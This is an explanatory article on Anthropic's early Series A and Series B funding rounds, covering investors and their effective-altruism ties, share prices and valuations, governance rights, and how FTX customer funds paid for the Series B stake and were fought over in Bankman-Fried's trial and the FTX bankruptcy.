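# Anthropic's early funding: the 2021 Series A led by Jaan Tallinn and the 2022 Series B led by Sam Bankman-Fried

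## The two rounds: investors, amounts and share prices

Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company best known for its Claude models, raised its first $704 million in two sales of stock to private investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the first, a $124 million sale announced in May 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second, a $580 million sale announced in April 2022. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The managers of the bankrupt companies sold the Anthropic shares in 2024, two years before Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. People still argue over how far the early investors' outlook shaped the company, who had a claim to the shares FTX bought, and whether the managers sold them too soon. Much of that argument depends on who paid, how much, and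 for what share of the business.

Employees of OpenAI, the firm that later released ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, as Forkast recounts. The siblings Dario Amodei (chief executive) and Daniela Amodei (president) led a team whose earlier research included GPT-3, one of the first very large language models. Anthropic had no product that year and little business to value. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its stockholders' returns. Its early investors were therefore buying shares that could rise or fall in value, whatever else they hoped to achieve. The purpose in the 2021 charter, which Willison (2026) quotes, was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". On the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its stock market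 listing, the last words are instead "the long-term benefit of humanity".

Those shares were preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary shares lack, such as being paid first if the company is sold. Start-ups sell preferred stock in rounds labeled by letter, so the Series A is the first large sale to outside investors and the Series B is the second.

### The Series A

Anthropic announced its $124 million Series A on 28 May 2021 (Anthropic, 2021). The money was for "computationally-intensive research" toward large AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on. Dario Amodei said the company would focus on research "in the immediate term", with deployment to come later. Besides Tallinn, the company named James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt as investors, and said there were others.

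Several of the investors had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes reducing risks from advanced AI. The Chinese business article *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (roughly, "The most regrettable investment in history"), published by Huxiu in 2026, describes Tallinn and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as well-known investors in EA circles. The Center for Emerging Risk Research was a Swiss nonprofit later renamed Polaris Ventures. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is not usually considered part of EA circles.

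McClave is harder to identify because Anthropic named him without any description in both 2021 and 2022, the second time as Jim McClave. The trade press has linked him to a firm called Infotech, but the link is unconfirmed.

The announcement gave no share price or valuation. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page kept by a firm that trades shares in private companies, lists 48,574,420 Series A shares at $2.57 each and a post-money valuation of $623 million, which puts the investors' stake at 20%. A post-money valuation is the value of the whole company implied by the price of the new shares, including the cash just raised. Sites that collect funding data often give $550 million instead, which would make the stake about 22.5% ($124 million divided by $550 million). That figure has no traceable origin and is less well founded than Forge's.

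Forge works from Anthropic's certificates of incorporation, the charters that the company filed with the state of Delaware. These are good evidence for the share price, since a charter normally fixes the original price of each series of preferred stock. They are weaker evidence for the valuation, because Forge has to estimate how many shares of every kind existed, and a charter gives the number of shares a company may issue, which can be more than it has issued. Forge's list of eighteen Series A investors is less reliable still, since it counts James McclLave and Jim McClave as two people. The $550 million valuation is best treated as unconfirmed, and $623 million as an estimate.

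### The Series B

When it announced the Series B, Anthropic had about 40 staff in San Francisco. It said it would use the $580 million to build large-scale infrastructure for experiments on the safety of models that take a great deal of computing power to train. Its rivals had richer backers to pay for such infrastructure. Huxiu points out that OpenAI had Microsoft's money and DeepMind was part of Google, while Anthropic had no cloud company behind it.

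Bankman-Fried led the Series B. He was the most conspicuous of the EA-linked investors, having said publicly that he made money in cryptocurrency in order to give it away. Anthropic named five other participants. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research had invested in the Series A. The two newcomers, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, came from Bankman-Fried's businesses. Unchained identifies Ellison as the former head of Alameda Research, the trading firm Bankman-Fried owned, and Singh as FTX's former head of engineering. Anthropic did not name Moskovitz or Schmidt as investors this time.

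The Series B shares belonged to a company, Clifton Bay Investments LLC (formerly Alameda Research Ventures LLC), although the announcement gave the impression that Bankman-Fried was the buyer. A spreadsheet of the FTX group's investments, leaked in December 2022, lists Clifton Bay's purchase at $499,999,900. PYMNTS reported that the spreadsheet covered more than $5.4 billion placed through ten investment vehicles, with Anthropic the second-largest holding after Genesis, a cryptocurrency miner. The Block's *Analysis of Alameda's and FTX's Venture Portfolio* (2022) warned that the list might not be complete, but omissions elsewhere would not affect this entry. Because Clifton Bay held the shares, they counted among the assets of the FTX companies when the group went bankrupt, and not as Bankman-Fried's personal property.

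Sources disagree on the date of the purchase. Huxiu puts it in October 2021, and other news reports on the bankruptcy also give 2021. The US government put it in April 2022, the month of the announcement, in a letter to the judge at Bankman-Fried's trial (*United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried*, 2023). These dates may both be right, because the leaked spreadsheet describes the deal as a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity"), under which an investor pays at once and receives shares later, when the company next sells stock at a fixed price. An investor who signed a SAFE in October 2021 might not have become a Series B stockholder until the round closed the following spring.

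The amount doesn't fit that explanation well. Investors usually write a SAFE for a round sum, and $499,999,900 looks more like the cost of a whole number of shares at a price that doesn't divide evenly into $500 million. The spreadsheet's compiler may have recorded the amount after the conversion into shares, or entered the wrong type of deal. It is plausible, but not established, that the payment came in October 2021 and the shares in April 2022.

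Regardless of when it arrived, FTX's $500 million was 86% of the $580 million Series B and 71% of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in the two rounds together. Other investors supplied the remaining $80 million of the Series B, and Anthropic did not say how much each contributed. The share from people and companies connected with FTX was more than 86% if Ellison and Singh invested their own money in addition to Clifton Bay's, but it remains 86% if Anthropic named them only because they worked for the group that was investing.

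### What FTX paid for each share

Huxiu, citing bankruptcy court documents, reports that FTX held 44,539,240 shares of Series B preferred stock. Dividing the $499,999,900 in the spreadsheet by that number gives a price of about $11.23 a share.

Forge's page also gives a Series B price of $11.23. Its totals for the series, $981.5 million and 87,430,352 shares, work out at $11.226 a share, which matches the earlier calculation to three decimal places. Forge's numbers come from Anthropic's charter and the other pair from FTX's side of the deal, so they would be very unlikely to agree this closely if Huxiu had got the share count wrong.

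The value of the whole company needs one more number, the fraction that FTX bought. Huxiu gives 13.56%. If $500 million bought 13.56% of Anthropic, then all of it was worth

$500 million ÷ 0.1356 ≈ $3.69 billion,

which corresponds to about 328 million shares at $11.23.

That is lower than the often-quoted $4 billion. The higher figure was already circulating on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In the discussion *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic*, one contributor took it from a press report and calculated that the Series B investors together owned about 14% of the company. At $4 billion, FTX's stake would have been 12.5%, one percentage point below Huxiu's figure.

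Forge's $4.02 billion valuation for the Series B probably includes a later investment by Google, so it doesn't clearly support the higher number. Forge dates the round to February 2023, lists Google among the investors, and puts the amount raised at $981.5 million, far more than Anthropic raised in 2022. The excess over $580 million is about $401 million, presumably Google's purchase at the same share price. Subtracting that from the valuation leaves roughly $3.62 billion for the company before Google's investment, within 2% of the result from Huxiu's percentage.

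It is unclear what the 13.56% is a percentage of. Investors often quote holdings on a "fully diluted" basis, which counts stock options and other promises of future shares as though the company had already issued them. Huxiu does not say which basis it used. If its figure covers only shares that already existed, the fully diluted total was larger, and so was the valuation. About 28 million promised shares would bring the valuation to $4 billion. The evidence therefore favors about $3.7 billion but does not rule out $4 billion.

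| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 28 May 2021 | April 2022 |
| Amount raised | $124 million | $580 million |
| Lead investor | Jaan Tallinn | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Price per share | $2.57 | $11.23 |
| Shares sold | 48.6 million | about 51.7 million |
| Portion of the company sold | about 20% | about 16% |
| Post-money valuation | about $623 million | about $3.7 billion |

*Prices and the Series A column's share count and valuation come from Forge; the Series B share count, portion and valuation follow from the calculations above.*

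FTX paid more than four times as much per share as Tallinn's group had. It is unsettled when the parties fixed that price. The rise took five months if they fixed it in October 2021, when Anthropic had no product on sale, or eleven months if they fixed it in April 2022. According to Forge's figures, Anthropic was still selling stock at the same price, $11.23, in May 2023, half a year after FTX's collapse, and did not sell a new series at $30 until October 2023.

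Every later sale of new shares also diluted the earlier investors, meaning that those who bought none of the new shares kept the same number but owned a smaller percentage of the company. The Series A investors' 20% of Anthropic shrank to a little under 15% by the end of the Series B, if the share counts above are right. In a court motion reported in *FTX Seeks to Sell 8% Stake in Anthropic for Sake of 'Shareholders'* (2024), the bankrupt FTX companies put their holding at around 7.84% as of January 2024, although they had not sold any shares. For their 44,539,240 shares to make up 7.84% of the company, Anthropic must have had about 568 million shares by then, some 240 million more than after the Series B. Dilution doesn't necessarily lose a holder money, because a smaller percentage of a company that has grown enough is worth more than the original stake.

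### The rights attached to the shares

Forge lists the same "1x non-participating" liquidation preference for both rounds. If Anthropic is sold or closes down, a holder can take back the original price of the shares or convert them one for one into common stock and take a proportional share of the proceeds, whichever is more. "Non-participating" means the holder cannot do both. All the series rank equally, so Series B investors would not be paid before Series A investors.

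The clause gave a holding as large as FTX's substantial protection in a low-priced sale. If another company had bought Anthropic for $1 billion soon after the Series B, FTX's 13.56% would have brought it about $136 million as ordinary stock. With the preference, it could have claimed its whole $500 million. FTX would have done better by converting only at a sale price above roughly $3.7 billion, the value at which it had bought in. The Series A investors had the same protection at $2.57 a share, but because they had paid so much less, they would have needed it only at a far lower sale price.

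Both series also carry a 6% dividend, which for FTX's shares would have been $30 million a year. The dividend is non-cumulative, so if the directors declare none in a given year, the company never owes it for that year. Young companies that spend all they raise rarely declare dividends, so this right probably had little practical value. These terms are ordinary for venture capital, and on these points FTX got no better deal per dollar than Tallinn did. But the charter treats the Series A as a separate class in certain votes about Anthropic's governance, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which is based on the charter and its earlier versions, obtained from Delaware.

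A charter describes classes of shares but does not list who owns them. After reading Anthropic's charter, AI Lab Watch still called the control of the various kinds of stock "a crucial open question". Neither funding announcement gives the size of any single investment, including how much of the $124 million Series A came from Tallinn, who led it, or how the other investors split the $80 million of the Series B that did not come from Clifton Bay. Investors and companies also agree to terms in separate contracts, such as the voting agreement mentioned in Anthropic's charter. If FTX did begin with a SAFE, that contract would have set the terms on which its $500 million turned into shares, including any discount or cap on the price.

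## What the investors' concern about AI risk meant for the company

Most of Anthropic's first $704 million came from people who thought advanced AI might end in catastrophe. Anthropic presented this as an advantage, saying that investors who shared its mission would let it concentrate on research. Some people with the same fears think the money added another competitor to a dangerous race, and Tallinn has been ambivalent about this. Critics of effective altruism see a small circle of donors gaining influence over a leading AI company and over AI policy. The disagreement is largely about how much power the shares gave investors and whether anyone else would have funded the company.

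### Ties between the investors and the founders

Tallinn was worried about AI risk long before Anthropic existed. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he was a skeptic until March 2009, when he spent four hours in a San Francisco airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent people warning about AI. Tallinn later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. In November 2020, six months before the Series A, Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, called him the technology investor who had "arguably done the most" about the danger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives, granted about $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn has said that roughly half of his philanthropy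 goes elsewhere.

Tallinn also knew Dario Amodei. They met through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. When Amodei worked at OpenAI, Tallinn met him regularly and offered to fund safety research there, but ended up giving OpenAI no money. When Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he contacted him immediately.

Moskovitz is connected to EA through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that distributes much of his wealth. Fortune (2025) describes the organization as one of the largest funders associated with EA. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, was once Dario Amodei's roommate, and later joined Anthropic.

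Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, citing *The New York Times*, that mutual acquaintances connected Bankman-Fried with Dario Amodei shortly after Amodei left OpenAI, and that the two men shared a concern about powerful AI. Bankman-Fried had also donated to several efforts to reduce the danger.

Schmidt does not fit this pattern, and it is not clear that the founders should be called effective altruists either. Semafor wrote in 2023 that both Tallinn and Dario Amodei believed in effective altruism, but that was the reporter's description, not Amodei's own. Anthropic did not mention the movement when it announced the Series A.

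These connections largely explain how a company with no product raised $124 million. Founders often raise their first money from people they know, but several of these investors, unusually, had views on how the technology should develop, or whether it should develop at all for the time being.

### What Anthropic, Tallinn and the critics have said

When Anthropic announced the Series A, Dario Amodei said he was thrilled to have "investors that support us in this mission". A venture capital fund has to return money to its own backers within a set number of years, so it tends to want products and revenue. Someone who invests partly out of fear of the technology might be willing to wait longer for them. Tallinn has written that the founders did not want venture firms' profit motive to play a big part in the initial strategy.

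He has also offered some evidence that the company behaved accordingly, saying in his 2023 interview with Semafor that Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier but waited to deal with safety concerns. It is hard to know how much the investors influenced the delay. The founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, so they might have waited no matter who owned the shares.

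Tallinn's reason for investing was different from Amodei's. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", and he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, including DeepMind, to do so. He thought that if AI companies were going to exist anyway, it was better for their owners to be worried about the risks. He was glad that Anthropic focused on safety, but from the start he also thought that "this is proliferation", because another serious developer would add to the competition and speed everyone up.

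By the time of that interview, Tallinn had decided the strategy was a failure. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, and neither Anthropic nor the other AI labs he had funded signed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading developers, but he was no longer sure it should be doing the work, and added, "I'm not sure if anyone should be."

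Tallinn was still describing the same problem three years later, on an episode of the podcast Manifold recorded in April 2026. He recalled that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had once planned to build a comfortable lead in AI, then stop and use the time to work on safety. Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round, said this plan stopped working once OpenAI was founded, followed by Anthropic and xAI. But he also called Anthropic's recent decision to hold back a powerful model, Mythos, the first serious counterexample to the rule that AI companies will not restrain themselves.

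Wei Dai, a computer engineer in the same circles who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He has said that he did not want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in the company's favor. Tallinn has called this kind of criticism fair, but he defends his investment. He argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so his refusal would have changed little. He also argues that the more his investments earn, the more he can give away, and that his giving matters most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares do well. He says that when he imagines having declined, the result doesn't look obviously better.

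Critics of EA start from the same network of people and reach a much darker conclusion. The conservative commentator David Strom made the charge in the headline of *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026). The financial claim has some basis, since FTX supplied 71% of the money in the first two rounds. The spiritual claim is harder to defend, because the founders had already set up the company and raised the Series A, with its research plan, before Bankman-Fried invested.

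Bass (2026) makes a more detailed accusation in a post on X that called for a congressional investigation. He writes that an "Anthropic Network" is "selling the problem, and then selling the solution". By his account, Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into a charity, the Good Ventures Foundation, where they now make up most of the portfolio. The foundation is the main funder of a group of organizations concerned with AI risk. These include METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and which Dario Amodei has proposed as an outside evaluator of Anthropic, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. Bass argues that METR cannot harm Anthropic without endangering its own funding, and that the journalism frightens the public into wanting the kind of regulation that METR would help to run.

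A foundation with most of its wealth in one company's stock has an interest in that company's success, and the people it funds have reason to care how rich it is. If Bass is right about the portfolio, an evaluator that depends on the foundation should disclose that dependence whenever it reports on Anthropic. But his account doesn't support his further claim that the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll. The money he traces goes from a foundation to other organizations, and Anthropic doesn't decide which ones receive it.

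His theory of motive is even weaker. Tallinn had been warning about AI for twelve years when he bought his Anthropic shares, so he can't have taken up the cause to raise their price. Alarm about AI also isn't an obviously good way to enrich an AI company. The institute Tallinn co-founded asked for a halt to the main work of Anthropic, which he partly owned.

### Votes and board seats

The critics can be right about the company itself only if its investors had some way to direct it, and FTX, the largest of them, apparently had very little. Tallinn has written that the shares FTX bought were non-voting, so although FTX owned about 13.5% of Anthropic after the Series B, it could not use those shares to help elect a director. Bankman-Fried may have influenced Amodei informally while Anthropic was spending his money, but he did not have the formal power that a stake of that size usually brings.

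The Series A investors were better placed because their shares count as a separate class in certain votes on governance. Tallinn, who had sat on DeepMind's board, also had the option of a seat on Anthropic's but declined it. He explained on Manifold that he saw a conflict of interest that would have interfered with his work at organizations such as the Future of Life Institute. He wanted someone he trusted to represent his concerns instead, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute who worked at Open Philanthropy.

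This episode is the critics' best evidence about the company's early years. Muehlhauser, Tallinn's candidate to oversee Anthropic, came from a grant-maker that the Anthropic president's husband had co-founded and that spent another Series A investor's money. Whatever one thinks of Muehlhauser's qualifications, the people involved were very closely connected. But proposing a director gives an investor only limited power, because the rest of the board can outvote a single director, who owes a duty to the company and not to the investor.

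By the time of its stock market listing, Anthropic had a structure that leaves early investors with even less. The central body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's S-1 registration statement divides power among five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors generally, including the public | One vote per share | Yes |
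| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

*From the S-1 that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026.*

The general vote covers the directors the LTBT does not choose. An early investor who bought every Class A share would still lose any such vote to the founders, by 50.1% to 49.9%. Ordinary stockholders own nearly all of the company's value but cannot elect a director without the agreement of the founders or the trustees.

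People disagree about how much power the trustees have. Skeptics have argued that Anthropic's managers have considerable influence over whom the LTBT appoints, while an Anthropic employee has replied that influence is not the same as formal control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and, together with the employees, can overrule the LTBT. He expects the trustees to take charge only after enough founders leave, and thinks they seem to be there more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. If he is right, the founders matter more than the trustees. Some founders have personal ties to EA donors, as described above, but they no longer answer to those donors.

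In March 2026, Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over the company's positions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Fortune (2026) found its investors divided. Many backed the company, but Jacques Tohme of the investment firm Amerocap said he "did not agree" with its position, and J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds was disappointed that the argument was taking place in public. As small stockholders, they could do little more than voice their objections to the press.

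Tallinn has hardly more leverage, by his own account. When the host of Manifold asked whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay Mythos, Tallinn answered "not directly". He said that each stakeholder has less of a voice as the company grows, and that decisions now come so fast that they are hard to follow from outside the San Francisco area. He doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

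The company's strategy supports his claim. Leading the Series A evidently did not give Tallinn a veto over what he fears most, which is AI that can improve and sustain itself without human help. He said on the same podcast that commercial pressure was pushing companies toward it. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core of Anthropic's business plan.

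### Whether venture firms would have paid

The other point in dispute is what would have happened without this money. If ordinary venture capitalists would have invested the same amount at the same time, the EA-linked investors mainly changed who would collect the profits, because Anthropic would have done its early research and joined the race anyway. If nobody else would have invested, Amodei's gratitude and the regret of those worried about AI risk are both well founded, because the EA-linked investors made possible both the research and another competitor in the race.

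Anjney Midha, a venture capitalist and early investor in Anthropic, remembers that the company nearly failed to raise money. According to the full title of his 2026 interview with the podcast 20VC, *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic*, 21 of 22 venture firms turned the company down. An automated summary of the interview, Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, adds that Midha had introduced the founders to these firms, that most of them asked what GPT-3 was, and that Anthropic lowered its target from $500 million to $100 million.

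Some details in the summary are unreliable. It credits Bankman-Fried and Amazon with rescuing this first round, but Anthropic named neither as a Series A investor, and Tallinn has written that FTX bought its shares later, when the company was well under way. Midha recalled the number of refusals from memory five years later, and no list of the firms has appeared to support it.

Tallinn, by contrast, has written that without him and Moskovitz, Anthropic would have had no more difficulty getting started and would have raised an equivalent sum, perhaps at a better valuation. He thinks that, at most, being able to point to like-minded investors may have helped with early recruiting.

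Both men have a reason to remember it as they do. Midha's investment looks more far-sighted if almost everyone else said no, while Tallinn would seem less responsible for the company's rise if other investors would readily have funded it. Tallinn's comparison with other companies founded by former OpenAI staff, which venture firms have been happy to fund, also needs some care. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed what investors would pay for, so money raised after that date is little evidence of what they would have funded in the spring of 2021.

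Without EA money, a smaller or later Series A seems more likely than no company at all. Even if Midha's number is exact, 21 refusals do not show that the round was impossible without it. One firm in 22 said yes, a round needs only a few willing investors, and Schmidt took part without belonging to the EA movement.

The Series B would have been harder to replace, because so much of it came from FTX alone. Google invested in early 2023, but it put in less ($300 million, according to Semafor) and did so after ChatGPT had come out. At most, FTX's money probably let Anthropic buy large amounts of computing power about a year sooner than it otherwise could have, which is a substantial head start in such a fast-moving field. That helped both Anthropic's safety research and its competitive position, and Tallinn's worry about proliferation seems to apply more strongly to the Series B, which he did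 not lead, than to the Series A.

### What the early backers have now

Part of Tallinn's case for investing was that he would spend the proceeds on making AI safer. For years he could do little of that with his Anthropic shares because they had no public market. He has acknowledged that this is a serious weakness in the plan, because if dangerous AI arrives soon, money locked up in a private company will become available too late. The listing in November 2026 should ease the problem. Tallinn still held stock in April 2026, but he has not published the size of his stake.

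The available figures for Moskovitz come from Bass, who says the Anthropic shares held by the Good Ventures Foundation were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later. Nobody has independently confirmed either number. If they are roughly right, Moskovitz has given up any personal profit on those shares, and the charities he supports stand to gain a great deal from Anthropic's success. Simple greed is therefore a poor explanation for his investment, but he still has a conflict of interest.

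FTX has held no Anthropic shares since the 2024 sale.

According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand. The first two rounds make up half of one percent of the total raised. In 2022, Anthropic had about 40 employees and good reason to listen to Bankman-Fried, whose firms supplied most of its cash, whether or not his shares had votes. An investor offering the same $500 million today would add less than 0.4% to what the company has on hand.

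## Whose money FTX invested, and who had a claim to the shares

Most of the $500 million that Bankman-Fried's companies invested in Anthropic came from FTX customers' deposits. Prosecutors presented the evidence for this at his trial in New York in October 2023. By then Anthropic's value was climbing, and his lawyers wanted the jury to hear about it. The rise also made ownership of the shares worth disputing, and a group of customers told the bankruptcy court that FTX had no right to sell them.

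### How customers' deposits reached Anthropic

FTX held money for its customers to trade with and promised to keep it safe. Alameda was the exchange's largest customer and its main market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell so that others can trade. In *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), the appeal ruling that upheld the conviction, Judge Barrington Parker describes two ways Alameda got the deposits. FTX co-founder Gary Wang testified that some money customers thought they were sending to FTX went into Alameda's bank account. He also said that he and Bankman-Fried had written "special privileges" into FTX's code, which gave Alameda a $65 billion line of credit on the exchange. Benzinga reported that by June 2022 FTX had only about $2 billion to back more than $11 billion of deposits.

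Peter Easton, an accounting professor at the University of Notre Dame, traced the payment to Anthropic in his testimony for the prosecution. *Limited Objection* (Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte, 2024), a court filing by FTX customers, has the transcript attached. Easton began with a Slack message in which Bankman-Fried said that $500 million had to go to Anthropic from an Alameda Research Ventures account. He then showed that customers' money moved through a series of Alameda accounts that took deposits, into an Alameda account that did not, and from there to Anthropic.

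Several of Alameda's accounts mixed customers' money with other money, so for many payments Easton could only work out the minimum that came from customers. He assumed that all the other money that had come in went toward the purchase, so the rest had to be customers' money. For Genesis, the cryptocurrency miner, at most $57 million of a $551 million payment could have come from other sources, so at least $493 million came from customers. His minimum for Anthropic was $384 million, according to White in *The FTX trial, day eleven*, part of a daily newsletter on the trial. That is 77% of the price. The customers say in their filing that the whole $500 million was theirs, which may be true, but $384 million is the safer figure.

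The defense replied that dollars are interchangeable, so nobody can know where a particular dollar in a pooled account went. That's true, but Easton's minimum requires only that there was too little other money to cover the payment. Bankman-Fried's lawyers also suggested that Easton had left out assets Alameda held on other exchanges, as collateral for loans, or in start-ups. Those assets might have helped Alameda repay customers later, but they were not in the bank accounts that paid Anthropic.

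The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. None of the counts concerned Anthropic alone, and the jury did not have to decide whose money paid for which investment. Much of the evidence concerned other matters, such as Caroline Ellison's testimony that Bankman-Fried told her to repay Alameda's lenders with customers' money. Parker's opinion lists "investments" among the uses of customers' money but does not mention Anthropic.

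The finding about Anthropic therefore rests mainly on Easton's tracing. The FTX estate (the bankrupt companies under new management) supported the finding in general terms, saying that FTX's ventures had been paid for with "comingled and misappropriated funds". The customers' lawyers wrote that Bankman-Fried had admitted this on the witness stand, but Parker records him testifying that he did not "take customer funds".

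### Whether the rise in value was a defense

Bankman-Fried told the jury he had believed that Alameda owned more than it owed, so customers could get their money back. Anthropic was a good example for him because, during the trial, it was seeking money from investors, including Amazon and Google, at a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion.

On 8 October 2023 the US government asked Judge Lewis Kaplan to keep Anthropic's current value out of the trial. Prosecutors argued that the fraud was complete once Bankman-Fried misused the deposits, so a later profit could not be a defense. They also said that start-up valuations were too speculative to put before a jury without a "mini trial" on what the bankrupt companies' assets were worth. They cited FTX, which investors had valued at about $32 billion in 2022 and whose shares were by then worthless.

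The defense said it wanted the evidence for a different purpose. Prosecutors had portrayed Bankman-Fried as reckless, partly through Ellison's testimony about how he weighed risks by their "expected value", the average result of a gamble repeated many times. According to Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment*, his lawyers argued that Anthropic's rise was relevant context for that testimony. This was their better argument, because it seems only fair for a jury told that his bets were foolish to hear that one of the largest had done well. But one success is weak evidence that a whole set of risky investments was wise, and he was on trial for using other people's money without permission, regardless of how well he invested it.

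Kaplan granted the prosecutors' request, reasoning that events after the money was misused were irrelevant. CoinGape's *Judge Signs Major Order In Sam Bankman-Fried Lawsuit* dates his order to 16 October.

Suppose someone takes $100 from a roommate's drawer without asking, bets it on a horse, wins $300, and puts $100 back before the roommate notices. He still took the money, and the roommate, who never agreed to the bet, would have lost the $100 if the horse hadn't won. This is true even if the bet was a smart one at good odds. Kaplan made a similar comparison in court, to a burglar who robs the Federal Reserve Bank, spends the money on lottery tickets and happens to win.

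FTX's gain on its Anthropic shares also came too late for the customers who wanted their money in November 2022. In May 2023 Anthropic was still selling stock at the price FTX had paid, so the stake was probably worth no more than its cost when FTX failed. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell within a few days. Bankman-Fried has continued to argue that FTX was solvent, and White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* quotes a post in which he defined that as having "more assets than liabilities". But he had told customers that their money was there. White's *No new trial for Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that Judge Maria Araújo Kahn made this point at the appeal hearing, saying that his misrepresentations were about liquidity, not solvency.

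The appeals court sided with Kaplan in June 2026. Parker relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2025 that someone who obtains money through a material lie commits fraud even if they didn't intend to leave the victim poorer. He also noted that the jury had heard Bankman-Fried's account of Alameda's finances.

The court did not fully answer one of Bankman-Fried's complaints. He said prosecutors told the jury the victims' money was gone for good, while he was not allowed to show that much of it might come back. Parker assumed for the sake of argument that it was a mistake to let prosecutors say this, but held that the rest of the evidence was too strong for it to have mattered. That is a reasonable ground for upholding the verdict, but it leaves open whether the jury heard a fair account of the losses.

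### The customers' claim to own the shares

How much of the $300 the roommate gets is a separate question. He gets his $100 back if he is owed a debt, or all $300 if the law treats the winnings as his.

FTX's customers could argue that they were creditors or that they were owners. An ordinary creditor of a bankrupt company has a claim to a fixed sum and usually has to share what is left with other creditors, while an owner can take the property itself, including any rise in its value. The customers therefore asserted a constructive trust, a remedy in which a court treats the holder of property as keeping it for its rightful owner. To get one, a claimant generally has to show that the holder obtained the property wrongfully, and then trace it into what the holder has now.

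The trust would also have limited what the estate could sell, because US bankruptcy law lets an estate sell only its own property. If a bankrupt company holds something in name only, the real owner keeps the benefit of it.

On 3 February 2024, the estate asked the court for permission to sell the Anthropic shares. Sunil Kavuri and three other customers objected on 16 February. They pointed to Easton's tracing and to FTX's terms of service, which said that customers kept title to their "digital assets". They asked for notice of any deal, the chance to bid with what FTX owed them instead of cash, and a separate account for the proceeds, but not for a permanent ban on a sale. They had already sued in January for a ruling that customers owned everything they held on the platform.

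The customers had a strong moral case, but several things stood in the way of a legal one:

- The clause they relied on covered digital assets, whereas Easton, in *FTX Failure*, a set of slides about his investigation, says that Alameda spent customers' "fiat" deposits, meaning ordinary currency. The objectors defined "digital assets" to include everything customers had deposited, but a court might not have agreed.
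- Nobody could say which customers' dollars had gone to Anthropic. Easton said so explicitly about another investment, in the trading firm Modulo Capital. A trust would probably have had to benefit a large class of customers, not the four who objected.
- If only $384 million came from customers, a proportional claim would have covered 77% of the shares, not all of them.

Setting assets aside for customers could also have been unfair to FTX's investors and Alameda's lenders, who were victims of the fraud too and would have been left with less. Bankruptcy courts are often wary of constructive trusts for this reason.

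The estate's lawyer, Andrew Dietderich, told the court on 22 February that the estate was selling the shares "as we are selling everything", according to Reuters' *Crypto exchange FTX to sell shares in AI startup Anthropic* (2024). That day the estate reached a compromise with the customers opposing the sale, and Judge John Dorsey approved the sale. The customers dropped their opposition in return for keeping the right to argue later that the proceeds belonged to them.

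They did not get the separate account. The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic* quotes Dietderich as saying that the proceeds of all the estate's sales were going into "blended unsegregated accounts". Mixing money usually makes an ownership claim harder to enforce, but he said FTX had $6.4 billion in cash, enough to pay any group that proved its case.

The compromise did not settle who owned the shares. Ownership mattered less than in most bankruptcies, because the estate already expected to repay customers the full value of their accounts as of November 2022, when cryptocurrency prices were low. If customers had owned the shares, they would mainly have gained a payment above that amount.

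### The government's forfeiture claim

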